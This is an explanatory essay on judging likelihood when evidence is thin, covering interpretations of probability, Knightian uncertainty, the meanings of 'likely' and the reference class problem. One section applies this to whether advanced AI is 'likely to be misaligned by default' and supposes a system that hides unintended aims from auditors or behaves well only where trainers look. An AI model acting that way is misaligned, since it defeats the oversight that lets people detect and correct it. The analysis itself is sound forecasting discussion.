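# Judging whether an outcome is likely when knowledge is too thin for precise probabilities

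## What a probability judgement is and how knowledge can be too thin for one

A probability judgement is a claim about how likely something is. It may be expressed as a number ("a 30% chance of rain tomorrow") or only in words ("she will probably win"). People make such judgements about coin tosses, operations, elections, wars and machines that nobody has built yet. For some of these, they can get a number from long records or well-tested theory. For others, there are few or no precedents, the experts' models disagree, and nobody can list everything that might happen. Someone may still have to say whether the outcome is likely, because a budget, a law or an evacuation plan depends on the answer.

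Under the standard rules of probability, which the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933, every probability lies between 0 and 1, the full set of possibilities has probability 1, and if two outcomes cannot both happen, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. These rules let one calculate some probabilities from others, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out, they do not settle where the first numbers come from. That depends on what a probability measures, which philosophers have disagreed about for well over a century.

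### Frequency, tendency and credence

One view defines probability as a frequency. If 12 of the 1,000 houses in a district burn in a year, the probability of fire there is 1.2%. Anyone can check such a number, but the view fails for events that happen only once. A coin tossed once and then melted down has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, even if it was fair. Some defenders therefore define probability as the frequency the results would settle on if the trial were repeated forever. Richard von Mises, who worked out the most careful version, accepted that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". By that standard, it is also meaningless to ask how likely a particular country is to leave the euro.

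Others treat probability as a physical tendency, or propensity. The philosopher Karl Popper wanted to make sense of statements from quantum physics, such as that this radium atom has an even chance of decaying within 1,600 years. In 1957 he proposed that the probability belongs to the experimental set-up, as its tendency to produce a certain frequency in the long run. Ronald Giere later allowed a tendency to produce a result on a single occasion, so that the theory covers one-off events. Donald Gillies objected that nobody can test a claim about a single-case tendency, and that its link with observed frequencies is obscure. Physics supplies a value for the radium atom, but no theory supplies one for a parliament's vote on leaving a currency union, even if that vote has a physical chance of going one way.

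A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A person can have a credence in anything she is unsure about, including one-off events and events that have already happened. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring credence by the price at which a person would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet. Suppose a ticket pays 1 euro if a certain country leaves its currency union by 2030, and nothing otherwise. If someone is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for 20 cents, her credence that the country will leave by then is 20%.

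The price also gives a reason for credences to obey Kolmogorov's rules. Someone who puts 40% on leaving and 40% on staying would sell a ticket on each for 40 cents. She takes in 80 cents and must pay out a euro whatever happens. Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. (Many people have no single price: they would buy at 10 cents and sell only at 30, which is one motive for working with sets of probabilities.)

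Actual bets are an awkward way to measure how probable someone thinks the most important events are. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended, when he could not have collected the money. The usual solution is to ask what price a person considers fair for a bet, without having them place it.

A person can avoid a Dutch book and obey every rule of the probability calculus while being certain of nonsense. We also want a judge, an engineer or an intelligence analyst to have credences that fit the evidence. Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, holds that how strongly evidence supports a claim does not depend on what anyone believes, so evidence may count strongly against a theory even if everybody is certain of it. Frank Ramsey, who did much to found the theory of credences in the 1920s, was sceptical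 of an earlier version of this idea. He said that he could not perceive such relations of support, and that people who claimed to perceive them disagreed. The dispute is unresolved, but for practical purposes it seems enough that some credences are better supported than others, which few people deny.

The three notions are related. If someone knows that a coin's physical chance of landing heads is one half, and has no inside information about the toss, her credence in heads should also be one half. David Lewis made this a formal principle. Observed frequencies guide credence in a similar way. When an event happens only once and no theory gives its chance, "likely" can still express a credence, and the speaker implies that the evidence supports it.

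### The vocabulary, on a railway platform

A commuter wonders whether tomorrow's 7:40 train will be late. Of its last 200 runs, 40 arrived more than five minutes late. Those 200 runs are her reference class, the set of past cases that she treats as similar to tomorrow's run and whose outcomes she counts. The share of late runs, 20%, is the base rate. If she adopts 20% before she looks at anything particular to tomorrow, it is her starting estimate, or prior. Odds express the same judgement as the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4.

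Then she reads that snow is coming and raises her estimate to 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. If she had instead counted only snowy mornings, she might have reached a different figure. Choosing which cases to count is difficult and is discussed separately below.

A year of a commuter's forecasts can show whether 50% was a good estimate of the chance that her train would be late, but a single late train cannot. She is well calibrated if the train is late on about 70% of the mornings to which she gave 70%, and likewise for her other figures. Ramsey gave a similar example about someone in the habit of judging yellow toadstools unwholesome. He thought this person's best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are.

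### Risk, uncertainty and the weight of evidence

The commuter has 200 runs to count. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight considered people in business who have no such record, and sorted probability judgements by their basis. We can calculate that each face of a perfect die has one chance in six without throwing it. Nobody can calculate the chance of a building fire from first principles, but insurers can count past fires. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither. His situation is so particular that there are too few others like it to tabulate, so he falls back on what Knight called an estimate, for which there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances".

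Knight, who was interested in profit, used "risk" for cases where one can calculate probabilities or count them from past cases, and "uncertainty" for the rest. A champagne maker loses a steady proportion of bottles to bursting, so he can include the loss in his price. It hardly matters whether the proportion is large or small, but nobody can do the same with the chance that an expansion fails.

Knight called the difference between counting and estimating a matter of degree, because nothing is absolutely unique and one can always form a class of cases by accepting a looser similarity. He also insisted that people do make probability judgements in unique situations, and even express them as fractions. Where a single case stands alone, he wrote, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable. Later writers often draw a sharper line than Knight did, with probabilities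 on one side and none on the other.

Knight also saw that one could form a class from the same manager's past judgements in all sorts of situations, rather than from other factories, and see how often he was right. He thought this worked only within limits, but it is close to what forecasters now do when they measure calibration. It can be used to check judgements about events with no close precedents, although a good record of forecasting elections a month ahead is weak evidence of skill at forecasting the next half-century.

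Knight also noticed that the manufacturer estimates both how the expansion will turn out and how far to trust that estimate. In the same year, the British economist John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability*. Its chapter on the weight of arguments, reprinted in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*, distinguishes the balance of the evidence from its amount. New evidence may raise or lower a probability, but either way, Keynes wrote, "we have a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". He called this a gain in weight.

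Two people can give the same probability while knowing very different amounts, and the difference may show only when they respond to new evidence. One person has tossed a bent coin a thousand times and seen 500 heads. Another has never seen it tossed and has no idea which side the bend favours. Both put the probability of heads at 50%. They then watch the coin land heads ten times in a row. A rule from Laplace estimates the probability of heads as the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. By that rule, the newcomer moves from 50% to 11/12, or 92%, while the veteran moves only to 511/1012, or 50.5%.

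Weight has no agreed unit, and Keynes thought we could compare the weights of two arguments only in a limited set of cases. His claim that new evidence always adds weight also looks too strong for the cases discussed here. An experiment that discredits a trusted theory is new evidence, but it may leave forecasters with less to base a forecast on than they seemed to have before.

Public decisions are harder still because they involve several parties, each with its own experts. To account for this, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, policy analysts writing for the RAND Corporation in 2003, defined deep uncertainty as a state in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities to put into the model, or the value to place on the outcomes. Disagreement about values greatly affects what to do but matters much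 less for judging what is likely. An incomplete list of outcomes matters more for that judgement, so this report uses "deep uncertainty" to mean that the parties do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the list of possible outcomes.

Much uncertainty is less severe than this. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, notes that missing data, measurement error and unreliable sources can affect any piece of evidence, and that they compound. An analyst with a trusted model can often account for all of them in the calculation.

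### Three ways for knowledge to be thin

The most obvious way knowledge can be too thin for a probability judgement is a shortage of past cases, though sometimes we can give a probability without them. We can give the chance of each face of a perfect die without any record of throws, and a physicist can give the decay chance of a very rare atom from a law that covers atoms in general. Where there is no such law, a handful of cases supports only a rough estimate of the frequency, and without any cases we can't estimate it at all.

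Lacking a trusted model is a different problem, and a long record can make up for it. Insurers price fire cover without a theory of why each house burns. But they rely on next year resembling last year, and Knight remarked that confidence in this rests on a prior judgement that does not come from the figures. When building materials or the climate change, a model would help insurers decide which part of the record still applies.

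Hardest to notice is an incomplete list of outcomes. Knight allowed for occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement. They cause trouble in the arithmetic. Suppose an analyst names four outcomes and divides 100% among them. Anything she has not named then gets a probability of zero, and zero is very hard to leave. The standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence E is

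P(X given E) = P(X and E) / P(E),

and if X started at zero, the top line is zero whatever E may be. She can avoid this by holding back a share for "something else". How large a share is another matter, since she has no record of the things that nobody thought of.

Four questions show how these gaps accumulate.

| Question | Past cases | Trusted model | List of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this coin land heads? | As many as anyone cares to produce | Yes | Complete, for practical purposes |
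| Will this driver have an accident this year? | Millions of drivers | Good for groups, poor for one person | Nearly complete |
| Will this country leave its currency union within ten years? | A few, mostly from other circumstances | Several, in dispute | Leaving and staying are clear; half-measures are not |
| What will a new kind of AI system do once it is in wide use? | Earlier systems, which may differ where it matters | None that experts agree on | Open |

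The driver is like Knight's insured building. The probability describes drivers like her, which is enough for her insurer because it insures so many of them. For the currency union, there are few precedents, and they fit poorly. Austria-Hungary, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union each left behind a shared currency that then broke up, but in each case the state had broken up too, and no country has yet left the euro. Even the meaning of "leaving" is unclear, since a government might issue a parallel currency and deny that it had left.

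Because the AI system is of a new kind, it is unclear how much we can learn from its predecessors. But how much we know depends more on the question than on the subject. There are plenty of precedents, from software and elsewhere, for whether a company will release a system by the date it announced. There may be almost none for how the system will behave when it runs part of a power grid. Someone who declines to judge either question because "AI is unpredictable" needlessly gives up on the release date, which is easier to judge.

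The work therefore starts with defining what would count as the outcome and what "likely" means for it. It continues with choosing reference classes, forming a starting estimate, breaking the outcome into steps and weighing the remaining evidence. It ends with deciding whether the evidence supports a single number, a range or neither, putting the result into words that readers will understand as intended, and testing it.

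## Fixing the question and what "likely" is compared with

Suppose someone worries that her country will "crash out of the euro". Nobody can say how probable that is until she says what would count as crashing out. To turn the worry into a question, she chooses an event, a deadline and any conditions under which the question applies. She also writes down the question's resolution criteria, which are the rules for deciding afterwards whether the event happened.

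Her event might be that the state pays most of its employees' wages in a currency other than the euro, and her deadline might be 31 December 2036. She adds that the question lapses if the euro no longer exists on that date, because the end of the whole currency is a different worry. She names a source in the resolution criteria, such as the finance ministry's accounts, and a substitute in case the ministry stops publishing them. She also decides borderline cases in advance. For example, if the government pays teachers in paper notes that shops accept at a discount, the notes count as another currency, whatever the government calls them.

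Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, proposed a test for whether such a question is clear. It is clear if a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future, but not what the questioner had in mind, could answer yes or no without asking anything back. She could answer the question about wages, but before saying whether AI will "get out of control", she would have to ask which systems, whose control and for how long.

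Clear criteria can miss what people care about. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a minister takes bribes, and resolves the question by whether a court convicts him within five years. She thinks there is a 40% chance that he takes bribes, and a 25% chance of a conviction if he does. Ignoring wrongful convictions, the probability of a conviction is 10%. Quoting that figure as the chance that the minister is corrupt would give a quarter of her actual estimate. She can still use the conviction question if she also says how likely he is to escape conviction if he is guilty.

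### How the definition changes the probability

If every case of one event is also a case of another, the narrower event cannot be the more probable of the two. This is easy to forget when two people use the same word for different events, even if the events differ only in their deadlines. If a country has a 2% chance of leaving a currency union in any given year, the chance that it leaves within ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. Within 35 years it is 51%. Two people who agree about every single year can therefore disagree about whether leaving is likely because they have different deadlines in mind.

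*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) illustrates the problem with a forecast of a 40% chance of rain. The forecast might mean that it rained at some point on 40% of similar days in the past. It might also mean that it will rain for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain, or that rain is certain and will cover about 40% of the region.

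The paper discusses rain because the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but doesn't specify which event the probability refers to. Suppose that one conversation in a million with an AI system harms the user, and that 10,000 people each have 1,000 conversations with it in a year. If the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one harmful conversation among n is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. That is 0.0001% for a single conversation, 0.1% for one user over the year, and 99.995% for all the users together. So a company that calls harm extremely unlikely and critics who call it almost certain can both be right, if the company means a single conversation and the critics mean all the conversations in the year.

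The chance of any harm during the year also depends on whether harms in different conversations are independent. Suppose instead that the harm would come from a faulty update, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring and would make one conversation in 1,000 harmful for the whole year. The chance that a given conversation does harm is still one in a million, but the chance that anyone is harmed during the year is now only about 0.1%. If the faulty update does occur, there would be thousands of victims.

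Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever interpretation of a risk gives the most convenient answer. The EU AI Act gives companies an opportunity to do this by letting them argue that a system on its high-risk list poses no significant risk in their particular use. The Act also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities and are "reasonably likely" to cause significant harm, and applying that phrase requires choosing both an event and a threshold. Gasiola and colleagues recommend that regulators require estimates under several interpretations. This seems sensible, since a company that must give its estimate per conversation, per user and per year has less room to choose a flattering figure.

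Conditional probabilities cause similar confusion. If there is a 50% chance that a company releases a product, and a 30% chance that the product injures someone if it is released, then the chance of a release followed by an injury is 15%. Critics asking how dangerous the product is need the 30% figure, while an insurer that must set money aside before the company decides needs the 15% figure.

### Five things people mean by "likely"

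People who agree on the event and its probability can still disagree about whether it is likely, because they compare that probability with different baselines.

The simplest baseline is a fixed threshold, such as 50% or the 66% that some official scales use. For example, a commuter's train might be on time on 80% of mornings, but snow has lowered tomorrow's chance to 60%. The train is then likely to be on time if the threshold is 50%, but not if it is 66%. A colleague comparing tomorrow with an ordinary morning would also be right to say that the train is less likely than usual to be on time.

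Others call an outcome likely if it is more probable than any single rival. In an election with five candidates, whose chances are 30%, 20%, 20%, 15% and 15%, commentators will call the leader the likely winner, although there is a 70% chance that someone else wins. An outcome with a probability above 50% is always more probable than each of its rivals, but with three or more outcomes the leader may be well below 50%. This sense of "likely" depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If only the two candidates on 20% share a party, that party has a 40% chance and becomes the likely winner when one compares parties instead of candidates.

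People often call the most probable of many amounts "likely" even when its probability is low. *What is a "likely" amount?* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022) reports six studies of this with 2,228 people. In the first study, people saw a bell-shaped curve of the possible costs of a Norwegian road, centred on £110 million, and filled in the range that experts would call likely. Their average range was £87 million to £132 million. Others, asked for the "most likely" range, gave one about as wide, from £91 million to £136 million. The project's own figures put the middle 70% of the curve between £75 million and £145 million. If the curve is normal, the "likely" range holds only about half of the probability.

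A separate group saw no curve and learned only that experts considered costs between £100 million and £120 million likely or most likely. On the same normal curve, that band holds less than a quarter of the probability. Yet this group gave it a higher probability than the others gave their own much wider ranges. So a speaker who uses "likely" for the peak of a curve may lead listeners to think the outcome is more probable than not. Teigen and colleagues conclude that "likely" implies a high probability only when there are two possible outcomes, such as a project staying within its budget or exceeding it.

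"Likely" can also mean more probable than usual. If a medical test raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the disease has become ten times more probable, but 999 in 1,000 patients with that result do not have it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished two meanings of "support" in the second edition of his *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1962). Saying that evidence E supports a hypothesis H can mean that H now has firm support, so that P(H given E) is high, or that E has increased the support for H, so that P(H given E) is greater than P(H). The test result increases the support for the diagnosis without making it firm. Conversely, a doctor who was 95% sure of a diagnosis and becomes 90% sure after a slightly discouraging result still has firm support for it, but less than before.

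In a fourth use, "likely" describes what would happen if nobody intervened. Suppose a river has a 70% chance of flooding a town this week if the town does nothing. There is a 90% chance that the town lays sandbags, which would hold back a flood 19 times in 20. The chance that the town floods is then 0.7 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 10%. A flood is therefore unlikely overall, even though it is likely by default.

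The default probability is easy to get wrong if you look only at cases where nobody intervened, because people usually intervene where they expect trouble. If surgeons operate on the 40 sickest of 100 patients and 3 of the other 60 die, the death rate without surgery looks like 5%. But if 32 of the 40 would have died without their operations, the rate for all 100 would have been 35%.

Finally, an outcome may be probable enough to act on. Say that the sandbags cost C and a flood would cost L, and assume for now that the sandbags always work. If the probability of a flood without them is p, the town expects to lose pL by doing nothing and C by protecting itself. It should therefore act if pL is greater than C, which means

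p > C/L.

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule. If the sandbags cost 1 million and a flood would cost 20 million, the threshold is 5%. A 6% chance of a flood is enough to act on, even though the sandbags will be unnecessary 94 times in 100. If protection prevents only a share r of the loss, the threshold rises to C/(rL), so sandbags that prevent half the damage are worth buying only if the chance of a flood is above 10%.

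The p in this rule is the probability of a flood if the town does nothing. A council that reasons "floods are rare here, so we can save money on sandbags" may be using a figure that is low only because the town has always laid sandbags.

The rule also shows why a forecaster should be careful about saying "likely" when she means "probable enough to act on", since people in the same valley have different costs and losses. A shopkeeper who can carry his stock upstairs for 100 euros, and would otherwise lose 10,000 in a flood, should act once the probability reaches 1%. A farmer who would have to sell his herd at a bad price might reasonably wait until 30%. If the forecaster says only that a flood is likely, she has chosen a threshold for them without telling them what it is, whereas giving the probability lets each of them compare it with his own threshold.

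Gasiola and colleagues object to setting the threshold by multiplying probability by loss, because the product can make an extreme but improbable harm look like a minimal risk. They read the AI Act as judging severity first. With some exceptions, the Act bans police from using live biometric scanning to identify people in public places, regardless of how likely a given use is to do harm. A defender of the cost-loss rule can reply that a very large L gives a very low threshold. But any finite L still leaves some probability low enough to ignore, and supporters of a ban may not accept that for some harms.

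### A threshold that the context sets

One might conclude that "likely" is hopelessly ambiguous. The philosopher Seth Yalcin and the linguist Daniel Lassiter have a tidier explanation, on which the word has one meaning and the context supplies a threshold. They compare it with words like "tall". A man of 1.75 metres is tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player, though his height is the same. In the same way, "X is likely" is true in a context c when

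P(X) ≥ s(c),

where s(c) is the standard that applies in c. Lassiter's *Gradable epistemic modals, probability, and scale structure* identifies the scale with ordinary numerical probability. On his account, "possible" means a probability above 0 and "certain" means a probability of 1.

This explains much of the variety. The standard may be 50% in a courtroom, the probability of the strongest rival in an election and C/L in a flood office. It explains the other two senses less well. If the standard were the usual rate, a disease whose probability had risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would be likely, but hardly anybody would say that. They would say "more likely", which needs no standard. And when someone says that a flood is likely by default, the standard may still be the ordinary 50%, but she is applying it to the probability of a flood if nobody lays sandbags.

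*Talking about probability* reports a test of how the standard changes. In the test, 425 people were told about a made-up game show in which two to five candidates win balls with their names on them and the host draws one of 100 balls to pick the winner. They judged whether it was true that the winner would "probably" be candidate A. When A had 40 balls and the other candidates split the rest equally, more people judged it true as the number of candidates rose.

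The simplest explanation would be that "probably" means having more than an equal share, so that the threshold for n candidates is 1/n. The same work tests a subtler explanation, that the threshold is where the word tells a listener most about what the speaker believes. Suppose there are four candidates, including A, the threshold is 40%, and the listener starts with no reason to favour any of them. If the speaker stays silent, the listener puts A's chance at 25%. If she says "probably A", he puts it at 55%. The model uses the threshold that does best, on average, at bringing the listener's credence up to the speaker's or close to it. Its predictions correlated at 0.94 with people's answers, compared with 0.88 for the equal-share rule. With only about 25 judgements for each condition, the evidence that the threshold moves is more convincing than the evidence for this way of calculating it.

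Some linguists agree that context sets the threshold for "likely" but dispute that the word's scale is probability. Klecha, in *Positive and Conditional Semantics for Gradable Modals*, observes that English speakers call a glass "half full" or "completely full" but do not call an outcome "half likely" or "completely likely". He infers that the scale for "likely" has no top or bottom, unlike probability, which runs from 0 to 1.

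Holliday and Icard (2013) question whether "likely" needs numbers, and defend an account of "at least as likely as" that doesn't use them. Such an account is useful when knowledge is thin. Someone may be sure that a country is more likely to stay in a currency union than to leave it, but have no idea whether the chance of leaving is 5% or 30%. They can say which outcome is more likely, but they need at least a rough number to use the cost-loss rule.

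### When the number stays the same and the feeling changes

Psychologists have found that an outcome can feel more or less likely even when people's estimate of its probability hardly changes. In *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect*, Windschitl and Wells (1998) asked people to imagine holding 21 of the 88 tickets in a raffle for a 200-dollar prize, which gave them a 23.9% chance of winning. Five other people held the remaining tickets. In one version, they held 14, 13, 15, 12 and 13 tickets. In the other, one person held 52 and the others held 6, 2, 2 and 5.

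The researchers asked 96 people how likely they were to win on a verbal scale from "impossible" (0) to "certain" (10). The average was 6.1 against the evenly matched guests and 5.3 when one guest held 52 tickets. Another 96 people answered on a percentage scale, and their averages were 33% and 31%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both estimates were too high, but people felt more hopeful when no single rival was far ahead of them. Windschitl and Wells call this the alternative-outcomes effect, and their explanation is that people quickly compare themselves with the strongest rival.

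A second study used easier numbers to test whether people had just been bad at adding up the tickets. In it, a girl hoped to draw a chocolate-chip cookie from a jar with two of them and seven other cookies. People were less confident that she would get one when the other seven were all oatmeal than when each was a different kind.

Windschitl and Young (2001), in *The Influence of Alternative Outcomes on Gut-Level Perceptions of Certainty*, showed 96 students a series of raffles. Moving tickets to the strongest rival made students feel worse about their chances, even when they still held more tickets than anyone else. In a later experiment, the effect was weaker but still present when the participant held the fewest tickets. The instructions asked for gut feelings and told students not to analyze carefully, so these results show what affects first impressions but don't show that a careful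 forecaster would make the same mistake.

*The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment* (Windschitl and Chambers, 2004) describes six experiments in which adding implausible alternatives often made the main outcome seem more likely, even though a new alternative, like an extra runner in a race, can only reduce the chances of the others. Windschitl and Chambers think that the weak alternatives make the evidence for the main one look stronger by contrast. The effect grew when people had to answer quickly. It appeared reliably in verbal ratings and in bets, but not in numerical estimates. This complicates measuring credences by betting behaviour, because people may bet on a feeling that their own numerical estimates do not reflect.

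*The Interpretation of "Likely" Depends on the Context, but "70%" Is 70%-Right?* (Windschitl and Weber, 1999) reports experiments in which people were given the probability, rather than working it out themselves as in the raffles. In one, people read about Janet, whose blood condition made her vulnerable to certain diseases. Her doctor had told her she had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria on her holiday. People were more certain that she would catch it if she was going to India than if she was going to Hawaii.

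The result is surprising if participants were comparing 30% with the usual risk. Malaria is much rarer in Hawaii, so 30% should have seemed more remarkable there. Windschitl and Weber suggest that malaria fits people's picture of India better. Some participants may also have doubted the doctor's figure for Hawaii, although later experiments in the same paper indicate that how well an event fits its setting can affect judgments separately from beliefs about how common the event is.

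If the threshold for "likely" depends on the rivals, people who felt likelier to win against five small holders may have been using the word correctly. On the psychologists' view, the word expresses an impression that can differ from what the person knows. Moving thresholds are a somewhat plausible explanation for the raffle result, but they don't easily explain the results for malaria or for hopeless rivals, whose presence hardly changes the competition. On either view, a forecaster who wants to tell people how probable something is should write down a number before choosing the word.

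The alternatives a question mentions can affect even numerical estimates. Windschitl also reports that smokers' estimates of their chance of dying from lung cancer varied with whether the question listed other causes of death. It helps to ask separately for the probability that the outcome happens and the probability that it doesn't, and check whether they add up to 100%.

### "Likely to be misaligned by default"

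Many arguments about advanced AI depend on the claim that it is likely to be misaligned by default, meaning roughly that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The clairvoyant could not say whether this is true. If a single unwanted act in a year of use is enough, a system that handles billions of requests will almost certainly count as misaligned. If the system must consistently pursue an aim of its own for months, against instructions, the probability may be far lower.

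The condition in a usable question might be that, by the end of 2032, a company has released a system that can do most office jobs without supervision. The event could be that, within a year of the release, independent auditors with full access to the system find that it has repeatedly acted against instructions to pursue the same unintended aim. This question has the same weakness as the one about the minister's conviction. A system that hides its aims well enough will pass the audit, so an adverse finding may be much less probable than misalignment.

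Suppose, for illustration, that two people agree that the system has an 80% chance of being misaligned if its developers make no attempt to shape its aims, 30% if they use only today's methods, and 10% after allowing for the problems they will find and fix before release. They also agree that the figure for earlier systems was 2%, that a delay would cost 1 billion and remove the danger, and that releasing a misaligned system would cost 100 billion.

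| Sense of "likely" | Comparison | Is misalignment likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Above a fixed threshold | 10% against 50% | No |
| More probable than any single rival | 10% misaligned against 90% aligned | No |
| More probable than usual | 10% against 2% | Five times more probable than usual |
| Probable if nobody intervenes | 80% or 30% against 50% | Yes if developers make no attempt, no if they use today's methods |
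| Probable enough to act on | 10% against 1% | Yes |

These two people could argue about whether misalignment is likely without disagreeing about any facts, largely because "by default" is ambiguous. One of them may mean that developers do nothing about the system's aims, and the other that developers carry on as they do now. A third person who replies that companies will surely fix any problems they find is talking about what will actually happen, and so hasn't contradicted either of them.

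How they divide up the outcomes can also matter. If nobody tries to shape its aims, the system has a 20% chance of having the intended ones. If the remaining 80% is spread evenly over eight unintended aims, each has a 10% chance, and the intended aims are the most probable single outcome, even though misalignment is four times as probable as alignment. If the raffle experiments are a guide, a reader who sees the eight aims listed separately may feel more hopeful than one who sees a single 80%, although nobody seems to have tested this with AI.

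Other disputes would remain even if everyone used the same baseline. People disagree about whether training a system to behave well gives it the intended aims or only teaches it to behave well where its trainers are looking. They also disagree about whether tests would reveal the difference and whether a company with competitors would delay a release after a bad result. The answers affect both the 30% and the 10%. How much would be lost through a delay is also partly a factual question, but how much weight to give to people who would benefit from an early release is a question of values.

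The two sides can find out which kind of dispute they are having by each writing down a probability for the same event, with the same deadline and the same assumption about what developers do. If both write about 30%, they have been arguing about the baseline or about what to do. If one writes 5% and the other 60%, they disagree about the facts or about what the evidence shows, and they can look for observations that only one of them expects.

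## Choosing reference classes

Once a forecaster has defined the question, she can look for past cases to count. Suppose a passenger about to board a small turboprop wants to know how likely it is to crash on this flight. Her flight belongs to every class in this table, which uses invented figures for the past ten years.

| Class | Flights | Crashes | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scheduled passenger flights | 300 million | 60 | 1 in 5 million |
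| Flights by this model of aircraft | 2 million | 4 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Flights by this airline | 400,000 | 2 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Flights by this model for this airline | 30,000 | 0 | None seen |
| Flights by this very aircraft | 9,000 | 0 | None seen |

Judging by the airline, her flight is 25 times as dangerous as it is judging by all flights. Both counts are correct, and the rules of probability do not favour either. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn pointed out in the nineteenth century that everything has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes, and Hans Reichenbach later gave the problem its name. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, define it more exactly. It arises when a case belongs to two classes, S₁ and S₂, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome F is more common in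 one than in the other:

P(F given S₁) ≠ P(F given S₂).

The model and the airline are such a pair, since other airlines fly the model and the airline flies other models.

A narrow class resembles the case closely but has few members. This model has flown 30,000 times for this airline without a crash, but if the true rate were 1 crash in 200,000 flights, the chance of such a record would still be 86%. The individual aircraft's own record is even weaker evidence. Passengers can only board an aircraft that has not been destroyed, so they will never find a fatal wreck in its history, however dangerous it is.

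Small classes also produce extreme rates by luck. Suppose 750 airlines of this size share the 300 million flights and are all equally safe. Each would average 0.08 crashes in ten years and have about a 0.3% chance of two or more. About two of the 750 will probably have two or more crashes, and those are the ones people hear about.

Estimates from broad classes are less affected by chance, but the members of those classes may be poor matches for the case being judged. Most of the 300 million flights were probably on large jets between large airports. Roth and Tolbert describe the same trade-off for a life insurer assessing Alice. If the insurer insists on past customers identical to her in every way, it will find none. It can relax the requirement in many ways, each producing a group with its own death rate.

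### The narrowest class with enough cases

Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest reference class for which one has adequate statistics. *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013) illustrates this rule with a baseball game. The Mets are playing at home, Dwight Gooden is pitching and Keith Hernandez will bat. A fan knows how often the Mets win at home, both overall and when Gooden pitches, but has no figures involving Hernandez. Under this rule, the fan should estimate the Mets' chance of winning from the home games Gooden pitched, and ignore Hernandez.

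The passenger gets less help from it. The rule tells her to skip the last two rows of the table, which have too few flights, but then she has to choose between the model and the airline, and neither class is narrower in the relevant sense. (The airline has fewer flights, but it is not a subset of the model.)

Roth and Tolbert discuss a starker case from the philosophy of law. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. The crowd includes 10 former Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only person in both groups. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we class him with the crowd, 10% with the scouts and 33% with the Canadians.

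With these numbers, we can do better than any of the three. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so at least one payer was both a scout and a Canadian. Only Alfred is both, so he paid. If 50 people had paid, we couldn't tell from the counts whether Alfred was one of them, and the rates would still conflict. Even so, this example is a reason to keep the counts as well as the percentages.

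The philosopher Henry Kyburg refined Reichenbach's rule by giving each class an interval, which is wide where the statistics are poor. On his version, a narrower class is a better guide than a broader one unless its interval contains the broader one's. Suppose the Mets win between 30% and 50% of home games, but the fan can say only that they win between 0% and 100% of home games with both Gooden and Hernandez. The broader class of home games is then the better guide. But if the intervals were 10% to 60% for the narrower class and 40% to 80% for home games, neither interval would contain the other, so the narrower class would be the better guide.

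If two classes conflict and neither contains the other, someone following Kyburg's rule uses neither and looks for a third class that doesn't conflict with them. As Loui notes, this usually means settling for a weaker conclusion. The passenger avoids an arbitrary choice between the aircraft model and the airline, but she may end up with a range too wide to tell her much.

### Does everyone have this problem?

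The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that adopting a different account of probability does not remove the need to choose a reference class. If probability is a frequency, it is a frequency within some class. If it is the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, someone has to decide which features define the set-up, such as whether a flight's pilot is tired or rested. A person can have a credence without choosing a class, but if her credences are to fit the evidence as well as obey the probability rules, she must decide which frequencies to fit them to.

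Loui similarly argues that people who start with an opinion and revise it as they watch games still have to decide whether to learn from all home games, Gooden's home games or games in which Hernandez bats.

Hájek concluded that the basic notion is the probability of something given a description. Venn's example was John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. On Hájek's view, we should ask how probable it is that Smith reaches 61 given that description, rather than look for a probability that belongs to Smith himself.

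In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) replies that even the description does not fix the probability, because two mortality tables can give different figures for the same kind of man. He treats every probability as the output of a prediction method, which specifies what to look at and how to turn it into a number. When doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they presumably looked at one genetic mutation and used the rate among women who had it.

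He concludes from this that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". He thinks the purpose of a prediction method is to predict how many events in some set will occur. So an insurer should choose the method that is likely to be calibrated on the policies it cares about, and doesn't need to ask whether the method gives each customer's true probability.

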